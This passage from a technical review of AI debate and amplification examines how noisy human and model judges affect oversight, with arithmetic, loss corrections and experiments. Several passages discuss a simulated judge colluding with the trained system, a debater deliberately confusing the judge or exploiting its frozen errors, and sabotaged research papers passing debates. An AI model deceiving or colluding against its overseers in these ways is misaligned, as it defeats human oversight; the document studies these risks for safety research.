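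The sketch assumes that random human errors "should wash out over the course of training", so it requires limits only on systematic error. People's answers must not be systematically too far from reality, and the simulated judge must not be systematically too far from the people it imitates. Whether an error is random or systematic depends on how developers build the simulation. If the simulated judge stores one sampled answer per question, the random errors become systematic and no longer wash out.

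For the first limit, the sketch suggests trial debates and comparisons with known answers in fields such as mathematics. Success there may not carry over to questions without known answers, where researchers can look for familiar biases but may miss others. Nobody knows how low the systematic error would need to be. For the second limit, the main worry is a simulated judge that deliberately misrepresents human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. Developers might rule this out by showing that the simulator is incapable of such deception. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

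Systematic error also weakens another of the sketch's safeguards. Before using a research paper that the agent has written, the company debates it several times and accepts it only if it passes every time. Suppose a false paper has a 10% chance of passing one debate. If the judge's errors are independent, the paper has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing five debates, but if it uses an argument that always fools the judge, it passes all five. The sketch notes that sabotage would have to succeed in every debate, and it depends on threat modelling to show that the agent couldn't manage this.

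The sketch restricts the agent to questions about AI research partly because moral and emotional biases are probably weaker there, though cognitive biases and reasoning failures probably remain. But in a separate comment, Irving notes that many organisations plan to automate safety research and that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. If the judges share that optimism, the full computation M will approve bad schemes, and so will a debate that reproduces M perfectly. Irving thinks protocols might correct for some kinds of systematic error, but he calls the problem "a big issue" that needs more work.

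### Two open questions from 2023

Brown-Cohen and colleagues ended their 2023 paper with two questions about flawed judges. One is whether debate can verify some class of computations when the oracle is wrong on a limited but arbitrary subset of questions, which may include those where errors do the most damage. The other is whether it can do so when the oracle makes arbitrary errors on a randomly selected subset.

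The post that proposes Bob rejection for the first case doesn't include a proof, and its result assumes unlimited computing power and a known μ. Chen and colleagues come closer to an answer for computations that tolerate a small fraction of wrong answers, although they use a single AI system and no debate. Suppose a computation tolerates errors in 5% of its answers, and people are wrong on 2% of the questions it asks. A system that defends a false conclusion must then give wrong answers to more than 5% of the questions. People will mistakenly agree with it on at most 2% of the questions, so they will disagree with it on more than 3%. Finding one of these disagreements with 99% probability takes 152 spot checks, compared with 90 if people are always right.

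This works because the computation is fixed at the start, so the AI system has little control over which questions it contains. In a debate where Alice builds the argument as she goes, she may be able to choose questions that the judge gets wrong. Limiting how sensitive her argument is to errors won't necessarily stop her. If she could pick any 99 of the judge's 100 frozen errors as her sub-claims, the vote would be unanimous and her argument would look extremely stable. The rules would have to specify which sub-claims count, for example by requiring her to include every published paper on the subject.

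If a deterministic procedure never asks the same question twice, frozen random errors affect a single run in the same way as fresh ones. When each answer has a probability η of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability below Kη, by the definition of the Lipschitz constant K. For the vote on 99 papers, K is about 2.8, so an error rate of 1% changes the conclusion less than 3% of the time. The 2023 protocol for a fixed judge would then verify that conclusion. But this holds only if whoever chose the procedure and the question didn't know where the errors were. If Alice proposes a plan for the judge to check, she can search for a bad one that the errors happen to favour.

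As of late 2026, no published debate protocol appears to answer either question in general for debaters with limited computing power. Li and colleagues and the 2026 revision of prover-estimator debate by Brown-Cohen and colleagues both treat the human answer as correct by definition, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* keeps the independent random replies of the 2023 model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for human mistakes but involves only one AI system. The open problems Li and colleagues list concern protocols for more sensitive arguments and don't include a judge who is wrong.

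## Noisy human answers in amplification

The danger in amplification is that human mistakes accumulate, even though no opponent searches for them. A person answers a question by combining answers to smaller questions, each of which may have been produced the same way, so a mistake in answering one of the smallest questions can carry through to the final answer.

### How the training loop uses human decisions

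Christiano and colleagues write H for the person and X for the model in training. People are too slow to answer every training question, even with X's help, so a second model, H′, learns to imitate them. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help. The system records every question, subquestion, reply and final answer.
2. H′ trains on these records to predict H's decisions, meaning which subquestion H asks next and what H finally answers.
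3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X trains on the resulting question-answer pairs, so that it learns to give in one step the answer that H′ reached in several.

Human variation enters at the first step and reaches X only through H′. H′ needs far less data than X because it learns only to split questions and combine replies. In the experiments, 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H were enough for each task, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples. But X keeps changing, so H′ has to predict how H would react to new kinds of replies, and the developers have to update H′ throughout training.

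Christiano and colleagues don't say whether H is deterministic or stochastic, or whether H′ samples its decisions or always takes the most likely one. Their networks can do either, because they assign a probability to each possible next symbol.

The algorithm that replaced the person solved puzzles such as finding the shortest path through a network of points, and it always received correct answers to basic lookups. To find the first step of a route in the shortest-path task, it asked X for a suggestion, then randomly chose either to ask X again or to try a random neighbouring point, and kept the closer of the two candidates. H's randomness was useful here because it supplied alternatives, and H kept the better one. Asking X again helps only if X samples its answers, since a model that always gives its most likely answer would repeat its first suggestion.

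Christiano and Amodei wrote on OpenAI's website that later versions of the work were likely to include feedback from actual humans. At least the rule for increasing the difficulty would then have to change. The puzzles became harder each time X predicted at least 85% of the recorded answers correctly. If H answers yes 70% of the time and no 30% of the time, a model that always predicts yes matches only 70% of the answers, and a model that samples answers at those rates matches 58%, so X would never reach the next level.

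### What imitation does with a 70–30 question

Developers usually train models like H′ with *log loss*, which charges the model −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the answer the person actually chose. If H says yes 70% of the time and H′ gives yes a probability of q, the average loss is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

With natural logarithms, the expected log loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 1.39 at q = 0.99, with a minimum of 0.61 at q = 0.7. Training with log loss therefore makes H′ learn the split in human answers, so H′ becomes a stochastic judge. The developers still have to decide how to turn its distribution into an answer.

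If H′ samples, it answers yes 70% of the time, like H, and copies H's random errors too. If it always takes the likeliest answer (the *mode*), it always answers yes. Taking the mode makes H′ more reliable than H when the 30% are slips, but hides people's disagreement when the question is a borderline case. And if H has a misconception and gives the wrong answer 60% of the time, taking the mode makes H′ wrong every time.

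Averaging is a third option when the answers are numbers, and it can produce an answer that nobody would give. Suppose the question is how many weeks a study of caffeine and learning should last, and 70% of people say 6 while 30% say 12. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to answer 7.8 weeks.

Even the mode is hard to define for longer answers, because these models write one symbol at a time. Suppose 40% of people answer "yes", 30% answer "no, the sample is too small" and 30% answer "no, the groups differ". The most common complete answer is "yes", but a model that picks the most likely word at each step starts with "no", because 60% of the answers do.

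### The ideal tree of copies

If training goes well, X ends up approximating a very large team of copies of H. Christiano (2018) describes the ideal version in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a post he first published in 2016. A man named Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH".

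The definition refers to how Hugh "would" answer and doesn't mention a distribution, so the simplest reading is that Hugh is a fixed function. Every copy that receives the same question and the same replies then does the same thing, and asking three copies is no better than asking one. But a real person's answer depends on how he slept and what he has just read. An imitation of Hugh on a randomly chosen day is therefore a draw from a distribution, although a perfect imitation of him at nine o'clock on one particular morning is still a fixed function.

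*Universality and security amplification*, a post about the same kind of system, takes the second view. Its author imagines many copies of himself working together and supposes that on one day in a million, he might have an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. He calls combining such copies into a more dependable group *reliability amplification*. The post treats situations that cause copies to fail as a separate problem, which matches the distinction between random and systematic error.

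Rare failures matter because the trees are so large. In the comments on the HCH post, a reader asked what a tree could solve if it had ten levels and each person thought for one day and asked ten questions. Christiano guessed that it could roughly get from no calculus to general relativity, though he added that most people are less optimistic. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion days of human thought, so a failure rate of one day in a million would produce about 1,100 failures.

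The commenters also noticed that HCH may not have a unique answer. If Hugh passes a question straight back to the machine and repeats its answer, any answer is consistent with the definition. Christiano agreed that the solution isn't unique when questions can lead back to themselves, and said that ruling out a bad solution would take work. Randomness can make the solution unique. Suppose Hugh has a 10% chance of answering the question himself, in which case he says yes 70% of the time, and otherwise passes it back. The probability p of a yes must then satisfy p = 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9p, and the only solution is 0.7.

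Christiano also defines more practical variants. One, HCHᴾ, replaces the imitation with an algorithm P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. That leaves the same choice between sampling and taking the mode. Another chooses the output that a human would rate most highly, so human noise enters through the ratings.

### A fresh answer for each call, or one stored answer

The same subquestion can come up in many parts of a tree. Vaniver, another commenter on the HCH post, pointed out that copies of Hugh might prove the same lemma thousands of times in different branches. Developers could save work by storing the first answer and reusing it.

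Suppose a question that the human answers yes 70% of the time and no 30% of the time comes up in 20 branches. If each call draws a fresh sample, about 14 branches will assume yes and 6 will assume no, so one argument rests on contradictory premises. If one sample is stored and reused, all 20 branches will agree, with a 70% chance that they all assume yes and a 30% chance that they all assume no. If the mode (the most common answer) is stored instead, they will all assume yes.

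Consistency helps some arguments and harms others. Suppose people get a question wrong 1% of the time, and the question comes up in 300 places in an argument. If the conclusion needs the right answer in every place, it fails 95% of the time with fresh samples (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), but only 1% of the time when reusing one stored answer. If the conclusion needs the right answer in just half of the places, it almost never fails with fresh samples, but still fails 1% of the time with a stored answer.

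Fresh samples also expose uncertain answers, because they can disagree. The algorithm that Christiano and colleagues used as H returned a question mark whenever the replies it received were inconsistent or inconclusive. If a wrong answer is stored and reused, the reply is the same every time, so this check can't catch the error and it persists.

Training can make X repeat one sampled answer to a question, even if nobody intends to store that answer. X sees each question-answer pair about ten times before the system discards it. The answer is not resampled between repetitions, so a large enough network may memorise it.

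### How errors grow in a tree

(The calculations for trees of people in the rest of this section are simple arithmetic, not published results.)

Suppose each question splits into three subquestions, over five rounds. The tree then contains 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 questions. If each person independently makes a mistake 1% of the time, the chance that nobody makes one is 0.99³⁶⁴, or about 2.6%. If the final answer depends on every sub-answer, it is almost certainly unreliable. The chance of no mistakes falls quickly with depth, from 88% after two rounds (13 questions) to 67% after three (40 questions).

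Now suppose instead that the three branches below each question are three independent attempts at the same yes-or-no subquestion, and the person goes with the majority. Let η be the chance that one attempt is wrong. At least two of the three are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The person then makes a slip with probability ε, which reverses the answer. The chance that the result is wrong is

η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

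For ε = 1%, the error rate is 1% at the bottom of the tree and 1.03% at every level above, however tall the tree is.

Von Neumann (1952) derived this formula in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* for machines made of parts that sometimes misfire. He showed that the error settles at about ε + 3ε² if ε is below 1/6. Above that limit, errors build up until the output is no better than a coin flip. For example, if each person errs 20% of the time, the answer at the top of the five-level tree is wrong 37% of the time, and each further level raises the error rate.

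Majority votes over more attempts tolerate more noise. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, found the exact noise limit for formulas built from parts with an odd number of inputs. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, extended von Neumann's analysis to majority votes of any size. The same reasoning gives a limit of about 23% with five attempts per question instead of three, and 34% with fifteen.

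### What redundancy costs

The redundant tree is reliable partly because the three branches under each question all repeat the same work. Its 364 answers therefore accomplish only what six people could do in a chain, each working from the previous person's answer. The chain would be wrong about 6% of the time, and the tree's other 358 answers reduce that to 1%.

If each person splits a question into three different subquestions and takes a majority vote over three attempts at each, there are nine people directly below every question and 66,430 in the whole tree. If software counts the votes, and one wrong majority is enough to spoil an answer, the error rate settles at about 1.1%. It settles only if each person errs less than about 3% of the time. Above that, it grows from level to level.

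Von Neumann ran into the same difficulty. Voting controls errors only when the inputs should all carry the same value. If they carry different values, as the answers to different subquestions do, his bound on the error grows from η to ε + 3η in one step. His general construction therefore repeats each part of the machine and takes votes in between. It works only for ε below 0.73%, a stricter limit than the 3% above because the parts that count the votes can fail too. Each extra level also roughly triples the number of parts, and he called the construction impractical.

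Von Neumann noted that no machine of this kind can be more reliable than its last part, so the error stays near 1% however much redundancy lies below. His solution was to carry each signal on a bundle of wires and never reduce it to a single one. According to Gacs and Reif (1988), his design replaces n perfect parts with O(n log n) unreliable ones, far fewer than tripling at every level would require.

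A similar saving is possible with people. Several people answer each of the 364 questions using the same sub-answers, and the system stores their majority answer for the next level up, so nobody has to redo the work below. The table assumes that any wrong majority makes the conclusion wrong.

| Method | Human answers | Chance that the final answer is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask each question once | 364 | 97.4% |
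| Ask each subquestion three times, redoing all the work below it | 66,430 | 1.1% |
| Three people per question, reuse the majority answer | 1,092 | 10.3% |
| Five people per question, reuse the majority answer | 1,820 | 0.4% |

Reusing answers is therefore a good idea when they were chosen by a vote, though it can be a bad idea when they came from a single draw. The method avoids von Neumann's limit because software counts the votes at the top level, so no one person's answer alone decides the result.

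### When redundancy is possible

Voting works only when answers can match, as yes-or-no answers and numbers can. Two good summaries of the same study rarely agree word for word. Another group could choose among the summaries, but that group can also make mistakes. Voting is harder still when the work takes several steps. If three people begin reviewing a transit plan in different ways, the second step of one review may make no sense after the first step of another. They would have to agree on a common approach, or finish their reviews separately and vote at the end.

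Voting also helps only if the question has a right answer. On a borderline question where 70% of people say yes, a majority of three says yes 78% of the time. Taking a majority of three such majorities raises this to 88%, and after five rounds of voting it is 99.99%. Repeated votes therefore turn a divided opinion into a nearly unanimous one, much as taking the mode does.

Mistakes must also be independent. Von Neumann acknowledged that letting failures depend on each other and on the state of the machine would be more realistic, but he assumed independence because it was simpler. Even then, he had to shuffle the wires between rounds of voting, because wires that branch from the same source carry the same error.

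In the training loop, asking X three times takes three calls rather than three whole subtrees. But all three answers come from one network. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which is about using AI agents to do safety research, warns that shared weights, training processes and data make the agents' work more correlated than human research. Any mistake X has learned will usually appear in all three answers.

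### What happened in training

The training loop never runs a whole tree. At each stage, a single answer from X replaces everything below it, and that answer may be an imperfect imitation. For one of their tasks, Christiano and colleagues measured accuracy by the number of splits a question needed. H′ working with X was slightly less accurate at each depth than X alone was one level lower, because it needed several of X's answers to be right. X alone was always less accurate than H′ working with X, since X was learning to imitate that combination. Even so, the method solved all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown compared with training on the correct answers.

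Imitation can also remove errors. In 2020, Richard Möhn used the same code but deliberately added mistakes to the overseer, which is H′ working with X. He reported in *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks* that X learned to be more reliable than its overseer. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2018 result, because the hand-coded algorithm in the original experiments made no deliberate mistakes, so X had few errors to filter out. When mistakes are random, a network that learns the underlying pattern needn't reproduce them, and imitation works like a vote across many similar questions. Imitation wouldn't remove mistakes that follow a pattern, because X would learn that pattern too.

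Möhn wanted to know whether amplification needs an explicit method for improving reliability or whether training alone makes it reliable enough. His experiment is only weak evidence because the model was tiny and the tasks were easy. He also says his own mistakes made some of the other results useless.

### Experiments with people

The non-profit Ought ran experiments in which people worked on pieces of a larger question. Ought (2018) describes two web apps built for this. In Mosaic, people answered questions by asking further questions, much as in HCH. Relay left out that structure so that Ought could see how people would divide up the work themselves.

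In the relay experiments, participants worked on a task one after another, for ten minutes each. In the discussion below *Solving math problems by relay*, one participant recalls a problem about prime numbers that needed a fast test for whether a number is prime. One person could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Another comment describes single experiments like this one as small data points that don't resolve the larger question. A relay also has no redundancy, so the only protection against a mistake is that a later participant might notice it.

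Ought's later work more closely resembled judging the leaf questions in a debate. Its project page, *Factored Cognition*, includes a January 2020 technical report on structured arguments for claims about movie reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Their judgments were enough to tell some valid arguments from invalid ones, because participants could spot implausible steps in arguments for false claims.

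A test like this is sensitive to noise because one mistaken objection is enough to reject a valid argument. If participants wrongly reject 5% of good steps, a valid ten-step argument passes only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If three participants judge each step and the majority decides, it passes 93% of the time, unless the missing context leads them to misread the same steps.

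## Training debaters and judge models on sampled verdicts

In amplification, a model learns to imitate people's answers. Debaters learn from verdicts, each of which gives the winner a reward of 1 and the loser a reward of 0. If the judge would side with Alice with probability p, her reward from a single verdict is an *unbiased* estimate of p, because its average over many repeated judgments is p. The estimate is noisy, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), or 0.49 when p is 0.6.

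Reinforcement learning can use rewards this rough. The training algorithm makes winning statements a little more likely after each debate, and over thousands of debates the noise in the verdicts mostly averages out. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) also sampled an AI judge eight times per debate and rewarded Alice with her share of the votes, so six votes out of eight earned her 0.75. Averaging eight votes reduces the random variation in the judge's verdict by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Human votes are expensive, and it is usually better to collect one on each of eight debates than eight on one debate, because that also averages over differences between debates.

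(The worked examples below are simple arithmetic unless a source is named.)

### What evenly spread noise costs

Suppose Alice would win with probability p before a random slip reverses the verdict with probability η, whatever the debate contains. She is then paid either for a win that survives or for a loss that gets reversed:

expected reward = p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η = η + (1 − 2η)p

The expected reward increases with p as long as η is below one half, so the better strategy still earns more on average. But noise multiplies the difference in expected reward between two strategies by 1 − 2η. The number of verdicts needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so noise multiplies that number by roughly 1/(1 − 2η)².

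| Flip rate η | Expected reward if p = 0.9 | Expected reward if p = 0.1 | Verdicts needed, compared with no noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 6.3 times |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 25 times |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | no number is enough |

For example, separating win rates of 50% and 55% by two standard errors takes about 800 verdicts on each strategy. At η = 0.2 it takes about 2,200. The last column assumes close contests like this one. If both strategies win about 95% of the time, verdicts without slips are nearly constant, so a 20% flip rate raises the number needed about tenfold.

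Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when a model drifts too far from its starting point. Flipped verdicts shrink the differences in reward but leave the penalty unchanged, so at a flip rate of η = 0.2 the penalty acts as if it were 1.67 times as strong.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a more general formula for automatic checkers of mathematical answers. If a checker accepts wrong answers at rate f and rejects right ones at rate g, the expected reward is f + (1 − f − g) times the true reward. Strategies therefore rank in the same order as they would under the true reward if f + g is below 1. Subtracting f from the checker's reward and dividing the result by 1 − f − g recovers the true reward on average.

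That correction cancels out exactly in one popular family of algorithms, which samples several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore apply the correction after those last two steps, and they report that it brings performance close to that of training without noise. By their formula, though, the uncorrected reward already pushes the model in the right direction on average, since adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the expected update. The improvement presumably comes from the size and variance of the updates.

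### When a debater can make the judge noisier

The formula means something different if η depends on what the debaters say. Suppose Bob has a weak case that would win 10% of the time if he presented it clearly. If he can use jargon to make the judge's verdicts flip 30% of the time, he wins 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 34% of the time. Any debater with less than an even chance of winning gains from raising η, and training will reward doing so.

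The verdicts alone aren't enough to detect this. A case that deserves to win 30% of the time, in a debate where the judge flips only 10% of verdicts, also wins 34% of the time (0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3). Correcting both win rates with an average flip rate of 20% gives 23% for each, which is too high for the confusing case and too low for the clear one.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that errors can depend on content, and that their correction leaves some bias when they do. They cite findings that some AI checkers accept between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that open with a phrase like "Let's solve this problem step by step". They say that their corrections still worked in tests with noise that violated their assumptions. This is reassuring about the error patterns they tested, but a debater can look for new ones during training.

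Debate has a built-in defence against Bob confusing the judge, because Alice loses whatever he gains from it. At η = 0.3 her win rate falls from 90% to 66%, so she has a strong incentive to explain what Bob is doing. Her success depends on whether it is easier to confuse the judge or to clear up the confusion.

### Wins, scores and majority votes

A losing debater may prefer to gamble, even without confusing anyone. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where only winning counts, so a player who is behind may start a large fight that worsens their expected final score but raises their chance of winning.

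Suppose the judge's impression of each debate falls between −1 and 1, and Alice wins if it is above zero. If impressions of her argument average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, she wins 16% of the time. A riskier argument that averages −0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.2 is worse on average, but wins 23% of the time.

Irving and colleagues think such gambles could be useful, since a losing debater might search for a subtle argument that turns out to matter. But lying can also increase variance. They suggest giving Alice a score a between −1 and 1, and Bob −a. The wilder argument would then lower Alice's score by 0.05 on average. The judge would have to supply more information, and Irving and colleagues were unsure how to ask people for such scores. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) explores a different label, in which annotators say which of two preferences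 is stronger. Judges could say which of two debates had the clearer winner.

Noise in the judge can partly make up for the missing scores. If speaking first gives a small advantage, a judge without noise would always pick the first speaker between equally matched debaters, and a slightly better argument would not change the verdict. If the judge's impressions vary randomly, and the advantage is a tenth of their standard deviation, the first speaker wins only 54% of the time. Small improvements in an argument then slightly change the win rate. Irving and colleagues note that noisy win-or-lose verdicts can act as smooth scores if the noise is large enough compared with the first speaker's advantage.

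Taking a majority vote removes some of this smoothness. If Alice wins each vote with probability 0.6, paying her the average of three votes gives an expected reward of 0.6. Paying for the majority gives 3(0.6)² − 2(0.6)³ = 0.648, and with 15 judges the figure is 0.79. This changes what the debaters are trying to maximise, and can reverse the order of two strategies:

| Strategy | Expected reward, average of three votes | Expected reward, majority of three |
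| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% of votes in half of debates, 20% in the rest | 0.550 | 0.538 |
| 54% of votes in every debate | 0.540 | 0.560 |

The majority rule favours narrow wins in many debates over decisive wins in fewer. It makes sense if the minority votes are mistakes, but if the split is the right answer, the average verdict is a better reward.

### Debaters predict verdicts and the verifier buys them

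In doubly-efficient debate, the debaters predict human answers, and only the verifier asks humans for them. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debaters base their predictions on what they learned in pretraining and in earlier debates. The human answers also correct these predictions, because a debater who relies on a wrong prediction loses the debate.

If it is impractical to collect even the verifier's answers from people, a judge model can supply most of them. Irving and colleagues expect it to need less training data than the debaters, since they assume that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. But the debaters and the judge model are then both predicting human verdicts. If they share a mistake about people, it may go unnoticed until someone checks the judge model against new human verdicts.

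In a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan, *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving wanted safety to come from honesty being the best strategy, not from keeping debaters ignorant of how people judge. He would not feel safe with a strong, malicious debater whose only weakness was a poor model of the human. He also wanted debaters to ask the human's opinion partway through a debate so that they could find and correct misunderstandings.

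### How a judge model learns from verdicts

The simplest judge model reads a debate and outputs a probability q that Alice wins. Training it on single verdicts with log loss (also called *cross-entropy*) drives q towards the true share of people who would side with her, for the same reason that log loss makes a model reproduce a 70–30 split when imitating human answers. Each debate needs only one rater, because the model can combine verdicts from similar debates.

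If ten people judge the same debate and seven choose Alice, developers can train on the *soft label* 0.7. This has the same expected effect as training on a single verdict, with a tenth of the variance. Soft labels are most useful when a large network sees the same debates repeatedly. It can memorise a single verdict and become certain about a debate that divides people, so one person's random slip becomes an error that the judge model always repeats. Memorising 0.7 does less harm. Training on the majority verdict instead teaches the model that Alice should win every time.

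Another approach, the *Bradley–Terry model*, gives each side a score and predicts the verdict from the gap between the scores. It is the standard model for preference data. It sets the probability that A beats B to σ(Δ), where Δ is A's score minus B's and σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). A gap of 0 gives even odds, and a gap of about 0.85 gives 70%.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people rarely err when one side is much better. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) varies the noise by dividing the difference in reward between the two options by a temperature T. If people label a pair correctly 90% of the time at T = 1, they label it correctly 75% of the time at T = 2. In a small simulated environment, the paper's method for repairing a flawed reward function worked as well at T = 1.1 as at T = 1, but did worse at T = 2.

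Neither version allows for a rater who clicks the wrong button on an easy question. Adding a flip rate does:

P(A wins) = (1 − η)σ(Δ) + ησ(−Δ)

This is the expected-reward formula again, with σ(Δ) in place of p. Its main benefit is that a few careless verdicts affect the scores less. When the gap is 5, the probability of an upset under Bradley–Terry is only 0.7%, so a single recorded upset pulls the scores strongly together. With η = 0.05, the upset is probably a slip under the model, and the pull is about nine times weaker.

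The flip rate can also differ between raters. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) compares a model that gives each rater a probability of answering correctly with one that multiplies Δ by a trust level. Trust is positive for a reliable rater, zero for a guesser and negative for one who reliably prefers the worse option. In the second model, reversing the sign of every score and every trust level leaves its predictions unchanged, so the data can't show whether most raters are right or wrong. Training a debater on the wrong version would optimize it for the opposite of what people want. Developers have to assume that most raters are right or check some verdicts independently.

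A single flip rate has the same limitation. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) estimates the rate from comparison data and notes that the data can determine it only if it is below one half. The method fits its scores on one part of the data and estimates the flip rate on another. Using the same data for both would make the estimate too low, because the scores would have partly adapted to the wrong labels. More careful judges could also recheck a random sample of verdicts. Cai and colleagues do something similar, sending some rejected answers to a second checker to estimate how often the first is wrong.

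### Correcting the loss for flipped labels

Developers can also correct the loss function. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with no separate judge model. If L(w, l) is the ordinary loss when w is the recorded winner and l the loser, the corrected loss is

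[(1 − η)L(w, l) − ηL(l, w)] / (1 − 2η)

At a flip rate of η = 0.2, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the ordinary loss minus 0.33 times the loss with the labels swapped. The errors from random flips cancel exactly on average. The book says that flip rates of 5% to 20% cover most real annotation noise. At η = 0.5, the formula divides by zero because the labels contain no information.

The correction can backfire if the network memorises its training pairs. The ordinary loss stops pushing a pair's scores apart once the gap is large, but at η = 0.2 the corrected loss always pushes with at least a third of the ordinary loss's maximum force. If the network has memorised a wrong label, the correction drives the scores further in the wrong direction.

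*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) uses losses that don't require knowing η. A loss is *symmetric* if a prediction's losses under the two possible labels add up to a constant. Flipped labels then only shrink and shift the average loss, so the best predictions stay the same for any η below one half. One symmetric loss is the distance between q and a label of 0 or 1. On a 70–30 question, its average is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, which is smallest at q = 1, so the model learns which side is ahead but does not learn the probability.

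These methods give different answers to the same data, because each makes a different assumption about the 30%.

| Method | Assumption about the noise | Win probability learned when 70% of verdicts favour Alice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log loss on single verdicts or soft labels | none is error, and the split is the target | 70% |
| Log loss on majority verdicts | the minority is wrong | near 100% |
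| Bradley–Terry | disagreement depends only on the score gap | 70% |
| Flip rate in the model, or corrected loss, with η = 0.2 | one verdict in five is flipped at random | 83% |
| Symmetric loss | flips are random and rarer than one in two | 100% |

If the 30% who disagree have a reasonable view, the last two rows remove part of the answer.

Recent experiments suggest modest gains from these corrections. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulates preference data with several patterns of flipped labels. When flips don't depend on a pair's features and those features are normally distributed, ordinary DPO already learns the right direction, so noise-robust methods can improve only the scale and calibration of its scores. The paper's own method, which gives less weight to suspicious labels, had relative errors of 0.285, 0.398 and 0.612 at flip rates of 20%, 30% and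 40%. A method that assumes a constant flip rate had errors of 0.289, 0.404 and 0.634, so the advantage was at most about 3%. Correcting for flips that aren't there can change the error much more. On clean labels, methods that assumed flips had errors of 0.25 to 0.72, compared with 0.162 without that assumption.

Finding the individual flipped labels is also hard. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates the probability that each label is wrong. After the researchers flipped 20% of the labels, the method gave a flipped pair a higher probability than an untouched pair about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The average probability was 47% for flipped pairs and 20% for untouched pairs, so the method was close to undecided about a typical flipped pair. The estimate also predicted where an independent model would disagree with labels that nobody had flipped. Some of those labels may be mistakes,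 but others may record a reasonable minority preference.

A large enough dataset can make up for a lot of random noise. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Bradley–Terry noise flipped 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The results still followed the scaling law found with noiseless labels, though less closely, and the paper's theory predicts that the law appears only with more comparisons than noiseless labels need. If those flips had been spread evenly across pairs, the formula would require about nine times as many labels. But Bradley–Terry flips fall mostly on closely matched pairs, where mistakes do less harm.

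Whatever loss they choose, developers also need to check that the judge model is *calibrated*. Among debates where it gives Alice a 70% chance, people should choose her about 70% of the time. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael described an earlier experiment in which an untrained AI judge believed a lone AI adviser about 90% of the time. In the follow-up work *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) first trained a calibrated judge and then trained debaters against it, using questions about stories the judge couldn't read. But a judge that is calibrated on ordinary debates may not be calibrated on those that trained debaters produce, because calibration is an average over a particular set of debates.

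### Does a debate give a weak judge better labels?

The methods above use the verdicts as they are, but a debate might also make the verdicts more accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal, tested this in May 2026 with AI judges on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with known answers.

A stronger model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. In debate, a critic agrees or disagrees with the proposer, and a weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The comparison condition is *consultancy*, in which the judge sees only the proposer's argument. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

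| Task | Debater | Judge | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points, not significant |

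In the three successful pairings, debate lowered judges' approval rate for wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and barely changed how often they rejected correct ones. Reducing wrong approvals is more valuable for training, because approving a bad answer teaches the model to produce more like it, whereas a wrong rejection only withholds a reward. In the checker formula, f falls while g stays nearly the same, so rewards separate good answers from bad ones more clearly.

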